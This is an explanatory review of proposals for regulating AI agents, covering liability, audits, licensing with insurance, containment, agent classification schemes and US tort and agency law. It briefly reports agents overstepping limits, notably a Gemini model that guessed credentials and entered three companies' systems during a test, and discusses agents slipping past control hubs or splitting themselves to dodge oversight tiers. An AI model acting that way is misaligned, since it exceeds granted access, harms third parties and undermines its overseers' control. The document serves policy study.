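# Regulating advanced AI agents: liability, audit, licensing with insurance, and containment

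## AI agents and the four ways of regulating them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with limited human direction. It acts through ordinary software, such as a web browser, a payment service or a company database. Companies began selling agents in large numbers in 2024 and 2025, and lawmakers, scholars and insurers have proposed four ways of regulating them. Liability makes someone pay for harm after it has happened. In an audit, an outside body examines a system or company against stated criteria. Licensing with insurance requires an operator to get an authority's permission before starting an activity and to carry insurance for harm to others. Containment controls what an agent can access, who may use it and whether it keeps running.

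### From chatbot to agent

Suppose a firm is sending three engineers to a client in Lisbon and wants a small program to track their expenses. If an employee asks a chatbot for help, it returns only text, such as a list of flights, advice on hotels and a block of code. A person still has to buy the tickets and run the code. An agent with access to the firm's travel account, payment card and servers can find, book and pay for the flights, then write, test and install the program. The employee may see only the result, so the agent could pay for flights in the wrong week, or install a program that overwrites part of the customer database, before anyone has a chance to catch the mistake.

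*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, also notes that an agent can do harm directly, for instance by breaking into a website, whereas a chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code the chatbot wrote. This matters in law because existing rules tend to be based on the assumption that a person stands between the software and its effects, as *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out.

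There is no agreed definition of an agent, as Singapore's technology regulator admits in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Staufer and colleagues got round this with four tests, all of which a system had to pass:

- It makes consequential decisions without continuous input from the user.
- It can carry out at least three tool actions on its own from a high-level instruction.
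- It chooses its tools and has write access to a computer, meaning that it can change things as well as read them.
- It copes with vague instructions and new tasks.

The survey also left out products that do only one kind of work, such as legal analysis. A statute need not exclude them, since an agent that only moves money could still do a great deal of damage.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it can choose its own steps without a human. The Lisbon agent would have a small action-space if it could only read flight listings, and a large one if it could use the payment card. It would have little autonomy if the employee approved every purchase. Both can vary within one product. Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy on a five-step scale, from a user who directs everything to a user who only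 watches. They found chat products that are at the bottom of the scale in ordinary conversation and near the top in a "deep research" mode. Two of the five browser agents in the survey did not let the user intervene once a task had begun. Schemes that sort agents into classes have to account for this variation.

Agents also fail in ways that are hard for regulators to detect. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. An improved version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The loss was trivial, but it came from a long run of decisions, some of them competent, and an inspector who looked at a single sale could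 easily have missed it.

### Developer, deployer, user and third party

Four parties matter when an agent does harm. The developer is the company that trains the underlying model. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. The user gives it instructions. The injured third party bears the loss, often without having dealt with any of the others. In the Lisbon case, an AI company is the developer, the firm is the deployer and the employee is the user. The third party might be a stranger whose website crashes because the firm's new program floods it with requests. Without a contract, that stranger had no chance to bargain for safeguards or refuse the risk.

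Real chains are often longer. The European Union's AI Act recognises a "system provider", which builds an application on a model that may come from another company, and IMDA's version of the chain adds platform companies and suppliers of tools. One company can also fill several roles, as OpenAI does by making both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, a business-software company, lets customers assemble agents from templates on top of OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues describe these agents as a joint product that neither side fully controls, because HubSpot cannot foresee every use and its customer cannot inspect the model.

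Writers on the subject do not all use "developer" and "deployer" in the same way. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, "developer" includes any company that significantly extends a leading model's capabilities, for instance by adding tools. A company that other writers call a deployer may therefore be a developer in that paper.

Nearly all 30 agents in the survey rely on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A rule for developers could therefore reach most agents through a handful of companies, but such rules are blunt. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, argue that deployers and users know more about what the AI is doing, and so are often better able to deal with harms that depend on context. IMDA's guidance holds deployers accountable for what their agents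 do. However, Mohanty (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds no settled framework for dividing liability along the chain from developer to user.

### The four modes compared

Each mode of regulation needs different information, at a different moment, from different people.

| Mode | When it acts | Who enforces it | What information it needs | What it asks of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | After harm, though the threat of paying works beforehand | Courts, when an injured person sues | What happened, who caused it, what it cost | Compensation; the company chooses its own precautions |
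| Audit | Before release and at intervals afterwards | Outside examiners, with a regulator, insurer or customer to give the findings force | Non-public facts about the system and the company, and a standard to compare them with | Access, staff time and usually a fee |
| Licensing with insurance | Before the activity starts, with a continuing power to withdraw permission | A public authority; insurers decide on cover and price | A forecast of which risks are acceptable and how large losses could be | An application, proof of safety, a paid-up policy |
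| Containment | Before and during operation | The developer or deployer through technical controls; a regulator if the law requires them | What the agent can reach and what it is doing now | Narrow permissions, human approvals, a working stop control |

Liability requires the least from the state in advance. Regulators do not have to agree on how much risk is tolerable, and a blog post from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, stresses this advantage. The drawback is that victims bear the losses first. Curl and Rozenshtein note that people without lawyers, and large groups who each lose a little, may never recover those losses, and that compensation comes too late for irreversible harm. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, also expects the prospect of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models.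 Because society relies on developers to find those risks, he wants rules that apply before harm occurs, alongside liability.

Audits address that shortage of information directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines them as checks of a company's safety and security claims, and evaluations of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep access to non-public information, including the inside of the model, the training process, governance records and interviews with staff. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and at the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Findings also become outdated, sometimes within days, because companies keep changing the model and the software around it. An audit needs a standard to measure against and some reason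 for the company to comply, and auditors can't supply either alone.

Licensing demands the most foresight. The authority has to separate acceptable from unacceptable risks before anyone has seen the system work, and a general-purpose agent may do thousands of different jobs. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined licensing and auditing among four leading proposals in the United States. They ask who in government would enforce the proposals, how to keep their scope from growing too broad, and which standards to use when technical experts disagree. They also note that around 2010 some commentators called for urgent restrictions on do-it-yourself biology to prevent dangers that did not materialise. A companion brief, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that setting up the necessary agency and criteria could take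 years and that the burden might fall hardest on smaller firms.

Compulsory insurance adds a second gatekeeper, an insurer with its own money at stake. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes one version, in which regulators would set a minimum level of cover and insurers would charge more for agents that score high on a measure of agency, unless the company added safety mechanisms. This arrangement depends on liability, because insurance can regulate an activity only as far as the law makes people liable for it (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025). If no court would make the firm compensate the owner of the crashed website, the insurer has nothing to pay under a liability policy and little reason to care about the harm.

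Containment limits what the agent itself can do. For the Lisbon agent, it could mean a card with a low spending limit, no write access to the customer database and a human check before any payment. IMDA recommends such measures, along with the rule of thumb that an agent should never have wider permissions than the person who authorises it. Containment is attractive because the firm needs to know what the agent can access, but not exactly how things will go wrong. But limits also make agents less useful, and people who must approve every step soon approve without reading. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an action, since a very low rate may indicate rubber-stamping.

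Documented controls are inconsistent across current agents. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four ran autonomously with no documented stop option. Nine had a documented sandbox or similar isolation, a sealed-off computing environment where mistakes cannot spread. The survey drew on public information and did not test the products, so some agents may have undocumented controls.

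### Legal terms

Claims for compensation fall mostly under tort law, which covers private wrongs other than breach of contract. Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, and the injured person normally has to prove that failure. The owner of the crashed website might have to show, for example, that a careful firm would have tested the program before letting the agent install it. Under strict liability, the firm pays if the agent caused the damage, however careful the firm was. Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong, as an employer is for an employee's. To apply it to the Lisbon agent, courts would have to decide what counts as a wrong by a piece of software.

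A licence here means official permission to carry on an activity, which the authority can withdraw, not a software licence. A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets a set standard. The EU has something close to a safe harbour for developers who follow its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. They are presumed to comply with the matching duties in the AI Act, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. This presumption helps them with the regulator but does not give them immunity when an injured person sues.

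Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is a current issue in the United States. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by Curl and Rozenshtein's count. In March 2026 the Trump administration urged Congress to set a uniform national standard. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary scheme for AI companies to share models with federal evaluators. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the order expressly bars anyone from reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

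### What kinds of evidence exist

Much of the case for and against these instruments is argument or analogy, because regulators have not yet tried most of them on AI agents. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Courts have only begun to hear the first sizeable group of tort suits over general-purpose models, and the best-known of those suits concern chatbots. Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents they studied.

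Conceptual proposals can show that a scheme is coherent, but little about whether it would work. Legal analysis is a prediction of how judges would apply existing rules, and is more reliable where the precedents are close. Economic models show how a company would respond to a rule if it behaved as the model assumes. The history of other industries shows what happened elsewhere, for example when car insurers pushed for airbags, but using it requires an argument that agents resemble cars in the relevant respect. What insurers sell, exclude and charge is firmer evidence, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk, though a refusal to cover may be due to missing data as much as real danger. Completed audits show what examiners could find with the access they had. Case reports, including those on the agent breaches of 2026, can establish that a particular control failed but not how often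 such controls hold, because an agent that stays within its limits rarely makes the news.

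## Conceptual proposals: which instrument for which class of agent

An agent that books meeting rooms probably shouldn't face the same rules as one that can move a company's money. Several researchers have therefore proposed sorting agents into classes, each with its own form of oversight. They disagree about which quality to sort by, and most concede that nobody can yet reliably measure the one they chose.

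Some legal scholars instead start with duties that cover all agents. Kolt (2026) proposes principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability, and warns that incentives, monitoring and other usual ways of controlling a human representative may fail with agents that work very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. The main argument for separate classes is proportionality, since a standard strict enough for the payment agent would be absurdly strict for the one that books rooms.

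### What to measure

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score agents on four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy (A) is how far the agent can act without outside direction or control.
- Efficacy (E) is how much it can change its environment.
- Goal complexity (GC) is how well it can break a goal into subgoals, put them in order and balance them against each other.
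- Generality (G) is the range of tasks it can do.

An agent's efficacy score depends on how strong its effects are and on whether its environment is simulated, "mediated" (it acts only through people) or physical. Each step up on either scale adds a point, but a system that can only observe scores zero in every environment. A robot with very limited powers in the physical world therefore gets the same score, E.3, as an adviser with considerable influence over what people do.

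For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, equipped with tools such as browser control. They give it A.3, E.3, GC.4 and G.3. It could carry out long sequences of actions without supervision, pursue several objectives and work in several domains, but it relied on a person for critical decisions. A Waymo self-driving car gets A.4, E.4, GC.4 and G.2. The car is more independent and can do more physical damage, but it can only drive, a difference that a single scale of "how agentic" each system is would hide.

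Each score bears on a different part of oversight. An agent at A.1 may need only periodic review, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and an override. Agents that act on the physical world call for impact assessments. A document summariser has a simple goal, so testers can compare its output with human-written summaries, but this kind of check doesn't work for an agent that plans over months and trades one aim against another. Generality helps determine whether rules should apply to one industry or many. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not assign liability, licences or insurance to particular profiles.

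The efficacy scale has a gap. The Lisbon agent pays for flights with no human in between but handles no tangible objects, so neither "mediated" nor "physical" describes it well. The same is true of most commercial agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix initial guidance and expect others to refine it.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* takes a different approach and looks for agency inside the model. It splits agency into three components: preference rigidity (how consistently the system keeps its preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds on its own assumptions without asking) and goal persistence (how doggedly it pursues a goal around obstacles). The idea is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a quality from the model's internal activations, for each component. An operator would then set a target between −1 and 1, and software would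 nudge the activations while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activations at a chosen layer, v is the direction associated with a trait such as goal persistence, and α is the strength of the push. The software adjusts α until a second probe reads the target value. An α of 1 shifts the reading by one standard deviation, which is meant to make settings comparable between models.

With a numerical measure of agency, regulators could require tests at standard levels of agency before release, set limits for particular industries, and impose a ceiling above which nobody may develop or deploy an agent. The ceiling would be a form of containment built into the model. This approach is still hypothetical. Earlier researchers used similar probes to read and adjust a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age or education, but this does not show that probes can control how persistently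 an agent pursues a goal. The measure would also leave out permissions. A model with a low score could still empty a company's account if it had the payment card, and a deployer could wrap it in a program that restarts it every time it gives up.

### Who answers for the agent

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief from a European technology-policy think tank, sorts agents into five levels by how much control the user has, as a basis for assigning liability after an accident. The approach follows the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to the company behind the self-driving system. An agent's level depends on how broad its tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can reach outside tools and websites. At the lowest level, a user closely oversees a narrow tool and is liable for most of what goes wrong.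 Developers carry more of the liability at the highest level, where the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement. "Developers" includes everyone who shapes the agent, from the maker of the base model to the firm that adds the surrounding software, because an injured person can rarely tell which of them was at fault.

The brief is inconsistent about when responsibility shifts away from users. The summary says the shift begins at level 3, but the main text treats users as in charge up to and including level 3. This leaves it unclear who pays when a level 3 agent causes harm. Interface is clearer about strict liability, which it considers unlikely to suit levels 1 to 3, possible at level 4 if safeguards such as sign-off for transactions don't reduce the risk enough, and more plausible at level 5.

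Interface recognises that if less control simply meant less liability, users could escape liability by giving risky jobs to the most autonomous agent on the market. It would therefore keep users responsible for choosing an agent carefully and overseeing it where they can. That duty matters more for agents than for self-driving cars, since no authority approves agents before people use them. Interface leaves open whether level 5 agents should need such approval in high-risk settings.

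In the meantime, existing law applies. In October 2026, four British regulators, covering competition, finance, data protection and communications, issued a joint statement on how current legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents (DRCF, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, 2026). Regulators and courts will probably decide cases well before anyone agrees on a scale of autonomy.

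In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) ask when an agent should answer for itself. They rate robots and software agents as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions: computing, physical presence, social involvement and thinking. Social involvement counts most, because people come to depend on systems they have a relationship with. They use the ratings to sort agents into three tiers. "Confined Actors", such as factory robots and recommendation algorithms, remain the manufacturer's responsibility under strengthened product liability. "Socially-Aware Interactors", such as companion robots and AI tutors, bring duties of care towards the people who rely on them. "CPST-Integrated Agents" (the letters stand for cyber, physical, social and thinking) would receive qualified legal personhood. Like a corporation, such an agent could make binding agreements, bear duties and answer for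 its actions.

Ning and Ding's tiers suit companion robots better than most of the agents companies now sell. A system with deep computing and thinking scores can remain a Confined Actor if it has no body and no social role. An agent that administers servers could therefore fall in the lowest tier, which is supposed to have bounded impact, even though it could take down a hospital's network. Ning and Ding acknowledge that systems without human-facing roles, such as trading algorithms, may need different definitions. Their middle tier also includes some protection against arbitrary deactivation, for the sake of people attached to the machine. This is humane, but it would be hard to combine with a rule that operators must always be able to switch an agent off.

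Legal personhood is the most disputed proposal. Critics fear "responsibility laundering", in which people avoid blame by shifting it to an artificial person, and Ning and Ding note that Idaho and Utah have already declared that AI is not a legal person. Instead of personhood, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends giving each agent an identifier that ties it to a legal entity with humans behind it, and putting off any decision on AI rights because the downsides of granting them would be irreversible.

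Other proposals would give agents a company instead of rights. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes an "A-corp", in which the agent holding a government-issued digital key controls the entity's assets. The agent then has a reason to supervise any subagents it recruits, since a reckless one could cause it to lose those assets. Fortune (2026) describes a Delaware proposal for a 30-month trial of autonomous entities, which would have to meet capital requirements and could lose their authorisation. Under either proposal, a victim would have assets to claim against, which legal personhood alone does not guarantee, but those assets might not cover a serious loss.

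### A ladder from class to instrument

*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes ETHOS, the scheme that comes closest to combining all four modes of regulation. ETHOS is built around a global blockchain registry. It rates agents on autonomy, complexity of decisions, adaptability and potential impact, then places them in one of four risk tiers. It also includes mandatory insurance, votes to approve high-risk agents and automatic suspension of agents that break the rules, so all four modes are present. But the tiers run from self-certification through audits to a ban, and the insurance isn't tied to any one of them. Some of the examples are also dated. Personal assistants are in the lowest tier, as "routine, low-stakes AI", a description that doesn't fit an assistant that can spend money on a company credit card.

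| Scheme | Class | Test for membership | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Restricted autonomy (A.1) | Automates a single task; the rest happens under direct oversight | Periodic review |
| | High autonomy (A.4) | Handles all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Continuous monitoring with an override |
| Interface | Levels 1–2 | Narrow tasks, substantial user oversight | Liability mainly for the user |
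| | Levels 3–4 | Broader tasks, shared control | Liability starts to move to developers; strict liability possible at level 4 |
| | Level 5 | Open-ended tasks, minimal human intervention | Greater liability for developers, perhaps strict; authorisation an open question |
| Ning and Ding | Confined Actors | One or two dimensions, minimal social involvement | Product liability and safety certification |
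| | Socially-Aware Interactors | Three or more dimensions, at least moderate social involvement | Duties of care and disclosure |
| | CPST-Integrated Agents | Deep on all four dimensions, with long-term goals | Qualified legal personhood and continuing oversight |
| *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* | Any measured level of agency | Probe readings for rigidity, independence and persistence | Tests, industry limits, insurance priced on agency |
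| | Above the ceiling | Reading over a legal maximum | Ban on development or deployment |
| Chaffer and colleagues | Minimal or moderate risk | Routine uses; sensitive uses such as education | Self-certification; disclosure, privacy and bias checks |
| | High risk | Critical uses such as medical diagnosis | Audits and continuous monitoring |
| | Unacceptable risk | Severe threat to rights or safety | Ban |

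None of these schemes is a ladder that starts with liability and climbs through audit and licensing to containment. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on liability for autonomous AI, calls for more research on how to combine approaches. Still, each rung has some support, and one can assemble a ladder from the parts:

1. Liability for bounded agents, which do narrow jobs with few permissions.
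2. Audit for agents that work inside organisations.
3. A licence and compulsory insurance for highly autonomous agents.
4. Containment for agents that may escape control.

The lowest tier matches the lower tiers in Interface and in Ning and Ding. It is attractive because a court can work out what a narrow tool did and who should have prevented it.

For audits, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists things an auditor might check. Most are ordinary office rules: no agent should both initiate and approve a consequential action, each should have only the permissions its role requires, and an identifiable person should answer for every agent. The paper puts more emphasis on speed, because a failure can spread through a group of agents faster than a person can intervene.

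Licensing has a precedent in regulated activities where an AI system carries out its own decisions without human approval. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that regulators there tend to require testing and certification before use, but adds that the rules are specific to each activity and so hard to generalise from. An equivalent of the driving test would be hard to design for a general-purpose agent, because nobody knows even roughly what its work will involve.

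Containment is relevant to existing agents as well as hypothetical ones. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google said in September 2026 that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had guessed credentials that it believed were within the scope of the test.

An agent can also be beyond the law's reach without breaking into anything. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, describes agents whose creator has died or disappeared, lives outside the courts' jurisdiction, or hides behind a shell company with no money. In these cases, liability can't be enforced against anyone. Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, replies that empty shell companies are an old problem and that nobody abandons the rules because of them. He also doubts the remedy Pearson endorses, which seems to presume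 that such agents seek to accumulate capital and want something the legitimate economy can supply. An agent with no use for a bank account would have little reason to comply.

The tiers make sense only if each adds to those below it. An agent in a sealed environment can still do damage there, and somebody should be liable for it. The tiers also mix criteria, since working inside an organisation describes an agent's setting, while high autonomy is a property of the agent itself. The Gemini model was an internal system under test, which would put it in the audit tier, but that classification no longer fit once the model reached someone else's servers.

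### Where the classes break down

If the Lisbon agent starts with read access to flight listings and the firm later gives it the payment card, it moves into a different class, even though the model and product name stay the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that new tools, memory or reasoning can change an agent's profile, as can adding it to a service with hundreds of millions of users. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly criticise the EU AI Act because its risk tiers depend heavily on intended purpose, while the risks of agents often come from new capabilities to act that have little to do with the original purpose. The change isn't always technical. In one of Ning and Ding's examples, a cleaning robot gradually becomes an elderly person's main companion.

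It may not be obvious what to classify. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that a "single" agent is often a collection of instances running on several models, and that agents can copy themselves, split and merge. If a firm divides one powerful agent into five weaker ones that pass work to each other, a regulator who examines them one at a time could put all five in the lowest class.

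A more basic problem is that more autonomous agents are not always more dangerous. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes autonomy from the power to act, much as IMDA does, and gives examples of agents with a lot of one and little of the other. An agent restricted to reading can run with almost no supervision because it cannot alter any records. Another may wait for a human to trigger every step and still be able to take irreversible actions. If the law required a licence above a certain level of autonomy, it would cover the harmless read-only agent but miss the dangerous one.

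Autonomy is still useful as a test, but only for some purposes. It helps a court judge who was in a position to prevent the harm, which is how Interface uses it. A licensing authority or an insurer mainly needs to know how large the harm could be, and the agent's permissions are a better guide to that. A scheme that uses one scale for both purposes will probably serve one of them badly.

Any threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it, which Ning and Ding call "tier gaming". For instance, a company might remove a robot's more obvious social cues while keeping people just as attached to it. Interface regards some of this as desirable. If level 5 agents faced a higher standard of care, developers might prefer to build level 3 or 4 agents that ask for approval before spending money. That is a gain if someone reads the requests, but a developer could add a "confirm" button that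 users click without looking, and claim the lower level. Ning and Ding propose independent audits that are based on how people actually use the system and give those affected a say. Audits are therefore needed at every level, if only to check that agents are in the right class.

### Reclassifying agents or governing actions

The straightforward remedy for agents that change class is to reclassify them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel favour reappraising each deployment regularly. Ning and Ding would require a new assessment after a major software update, after a set period such as 12 months, or when users report that their relationship with the system has changed. The operator would then get a grace period to meet the new tier's duties. Their list doesn't mention new permissions, which seem the obvious trigger to add, since a deployer can give an agent a payment card long before the next annual review.

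Chaffer and colleagues want reclassification to be automatic. Data feeds would report each agent's performance to the registry, where software would move the agent up or down a tier, or suspend it. That would be fast, but every decision would depend on the feeds. Even an accurate record of how well an agent booked flights last month is weak evidence of what it might do with write access to a customer database.

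The alternative is to regulate what agents do instead of classifying them. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) starts from how institutions treat doctors. Nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each confirmed by an independent source. Likewise, an AI agent could plan as it liked but would have no power to carry out designated high-risk actions itself.

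For the Lisbon agent, installing the expenses program on a live server could work like this:

1. The agent tells a control hub what it intends to do. The hub issues a unique identifier for that action and a list of the evidence required.
2. The agent collects the evidence from independent services, which might cover testing, code review and security scanning. Each service signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
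3. The hub checks the signatures, confirms that nothing is missing, out of date or borrowed from another request, and applies a fixed rule. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the tests must pass and cover at least 80% of the code, two reviewers must approve, and the scan must find no serious vulnerabilities.
4. If the rule is satisfied, the hub performs the action or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission to do so. Otherwise it refuses. It records the decision in a log that reveals tampering.

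The agent can carry the evidence but can't forge it, because it doesn't hold the signing keys. This mechanism deals with the problem of classifying agents, because installing software on a live server is the same action whichever agent attempts it and however many tools that agent has recently acquired. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a working prototype, which shows that the mechanism can run but does not show whether it would prevent accidents in a real company.

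Salfeld-Nebgen leaves the organisation to decide which actions are high-risk. That still requires classification, although a list of high-risk actions should be easier to maintain than a ranking of agents. The hub can verify who signed a statement, but not whether it is true. Collecting several signatures also takes time, which is tolerable for a prescription but not for thousands of routine operations a day. The list of high-risk actions could be shortened by making more actions reversible, an idea that appears in research Lawfare describes on infrastructure for agents.

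It is harder to control an agent that reaches a harmful result through steps that are each acceptable, a possibility Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a quarterly report by reading customer records, querying financial databases, collecting data on competitors and emailing the result. Each step might be permitted, but combining the output of two of them could carry information across a barrier the company is required to maintain. Ordinary access controls rarely account for what the agent did earlier. The paper proposes rules that cover the whole path, so permission to send the email could depend on which databases the agent had just read. Such rules catch more harmful combinations, but the company has to track every step, and an agent may take a different path each time it does the same task.

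Rules for actions also work only if the agent cannot bypass the hub. If it can find or guess a password for the live server, as the Gemini model did with other companies' systems, it can act without the hub's approval. Governing actions therefore requires at least enough containment to keep credentials away from the agent. It also doesn't settle who should pay if the program crashes a stranger's website even though all the evidence was in order.

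## Legal analysis: who is liable when an agent does harm

Suppose the Lisbon agent installs its expenses program, which starts checking hotel prices several hundred times a second. The traffic crashes a small guesthouse's website and corrupts its bookings database. The owner loses a weekend's trade and must pay a technician to restore the records. She has no contract with the firm or the agent's developer, so she needs a legal doctrine that covers her loss and a defendant it applies to.

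Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who pays for the damage rogue agents do, or how careful companies have to be. Most American tort law is also state law, so the answers can differ between states.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the owner would have to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the crash, and that her loss is of a kind the law compensates.

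She would most likely sue the firm and could argue that a careful firm would have limited how often the program contacted other people's websites. But if an engineer read the code, ran sensible tests and restricted the agent's permissions, the firm may have done everything a court would expect. Her negligence claim would then fail, even though nobody doubts that the program crashed her site. Negligence depends on what people did beforehand, and an agent can do damage even when everyone was careful.

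Courts sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. They do so only where such accidents rarely happen without carelessness, and nobody has enough experience with agents to know whether that is true of the accidents they cause.

A claim against the developer is harder still, because it is unclear what duty an AI company owes to strangers. Reason (2025) suggested that two cases over teenagers' suicides, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, could soon clarify whether AI companies have a duty of care. The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, so that case will not answer the question. Both cases concern people who talked to a chatbot for months, whereas the guesthouse owner never used the product. The developer also holds the evidence of how it tested its model, and she would normally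 see it only if her claim survived the first attempts to dismiss it.

Each defendant can blame the other. The firm can argue that nobody would have expected this from a reputable model, and the developer can argue that the firm chose to let the agent install software on a live server. The agent's unpredictability helps the defence to a limited extent, because the victim usually has to show only that the general type of harm was foreseeable, and programs have been overloading websites for decades. The agent breaches of 2026 will also make it harder for any developer to argue that unauthorised access was unforeseeable.

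Her last problem is that most US courts do not let a stranger recover financial losses in negligence unless they follow from an injury or damage to property. The corrupted database is therefore her best argument, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose. If the program had merely slowed her site until customers booked elsewhere, she would probably recover nothing.

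### Product liability

A product liability claim is made against the developer. The owner would have to show that the agent was defective when it left the developer's control and that the defect caused her loss. A bystander can bring such a claim, and in principle she doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless.

American law recognises three types of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked bottle in a good batch, and is of little use here because customers generally receive the same model. A failure to warn is more useful to the firm than to the owner, who would never have seen the warning. That leaves design defects, for which many states require the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the company could have made at acceptable cost. She might propose a built-in cap on outgoing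 requests, or a compulsory trial run before the agent installs anything. An alternative to the model itself would be much harder to propose, because nobody can identify the part of a neural network that caused the bad decision.

Many courts have also doubted that software is a product. The American Law Institute's restatement of product liability, a summary of case law that judges often follow, defines a product mainly as tangible personal property. In May 2025, the federal judge in *Garcia* let product liability claims over a chatbot app proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Claims over an agent that crashes a website should fit that distinction more easily, because the damage comes from what the agent did. But other courts need not follow the ruling, because it came from a trial court.

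The firm isn't liable under this route because it used the agent but didn't sell it. The developer may argue that the firm's tools and settings made a safe product dangerous. The rule against recovering purely financial losses also applies here.

### Agency law and vicarious liability

In a different case, the agent mistakenly pays a non-refundable deposit for thirty hotel rooms in Lisbon instead of three, and the firm wants its money back.

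If a human travel clerk had made the booking, agency law would determine who was liable. The firm would be bound if it had authorised the clerk to book thirty rooms, or if its conduct had given the hotel good reason to think it had. A clerk who exceeded the firm's instructions might have to compensate it. However, the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a program can't be an agent in the legal sense. The firm is therefore in much the same position as if an employee had typed the wrong number. Unless the hotel knew or should have known about the mistake, the firm will probably have to pay. It can't recover the money from the software, so it could recover it only from the developer, under their contract.

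A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages. What a chatbot tells customers on a company's website is easy to treat as the company's own statement, but it is less obvious that everything an agent does to a stranger's server is the company's own act.

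Vicarious liability would seem to be the natural solution for the guesthouse owner. Had a human programmer crashed her site, she would have to show three things:

1. The programmer was the firm's employee.
2. The programmer committed a tort, such as negligence.
3. The programmer did so in the course of the job.

The firm would then have to pay even if it had hired and supervised carefully. The usual justification is that a business that profits from other people's work should pay for the harm that work causes, and this applies equally well to an agent's work.

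The claim fails at the second step. A tort is a breach of a legal duty, and software has no legal duties. The agent can't be negligent, so there is no wrong for which the firm could be vicariously liable. Criminal law has a similar gap, because the main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In the same article, Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for. He may be overstating the problem, since a careless deployer can still be liable for its own negligence, but he is right about cases in which every human was careful.

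The other two steps are also awkward to apply. The firm gives the agent its instructions, but the developer trained it and can change its behaviour overnight, so either could count as the employer. The third step excludes a "frolic", in which an employee abandons the employer's business for their own purposes. Kolt quotes a legal scholar who wrote in 2000 that a computer, outside science fiction, would not go on a frolic. Some of the 2026 breaches look rather like frolics, but an employee who breaks the rules to get the job done usually remains within the course of employment. By that test, an agent that guesses a password to finish its task would too.

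### Giving software legal duties

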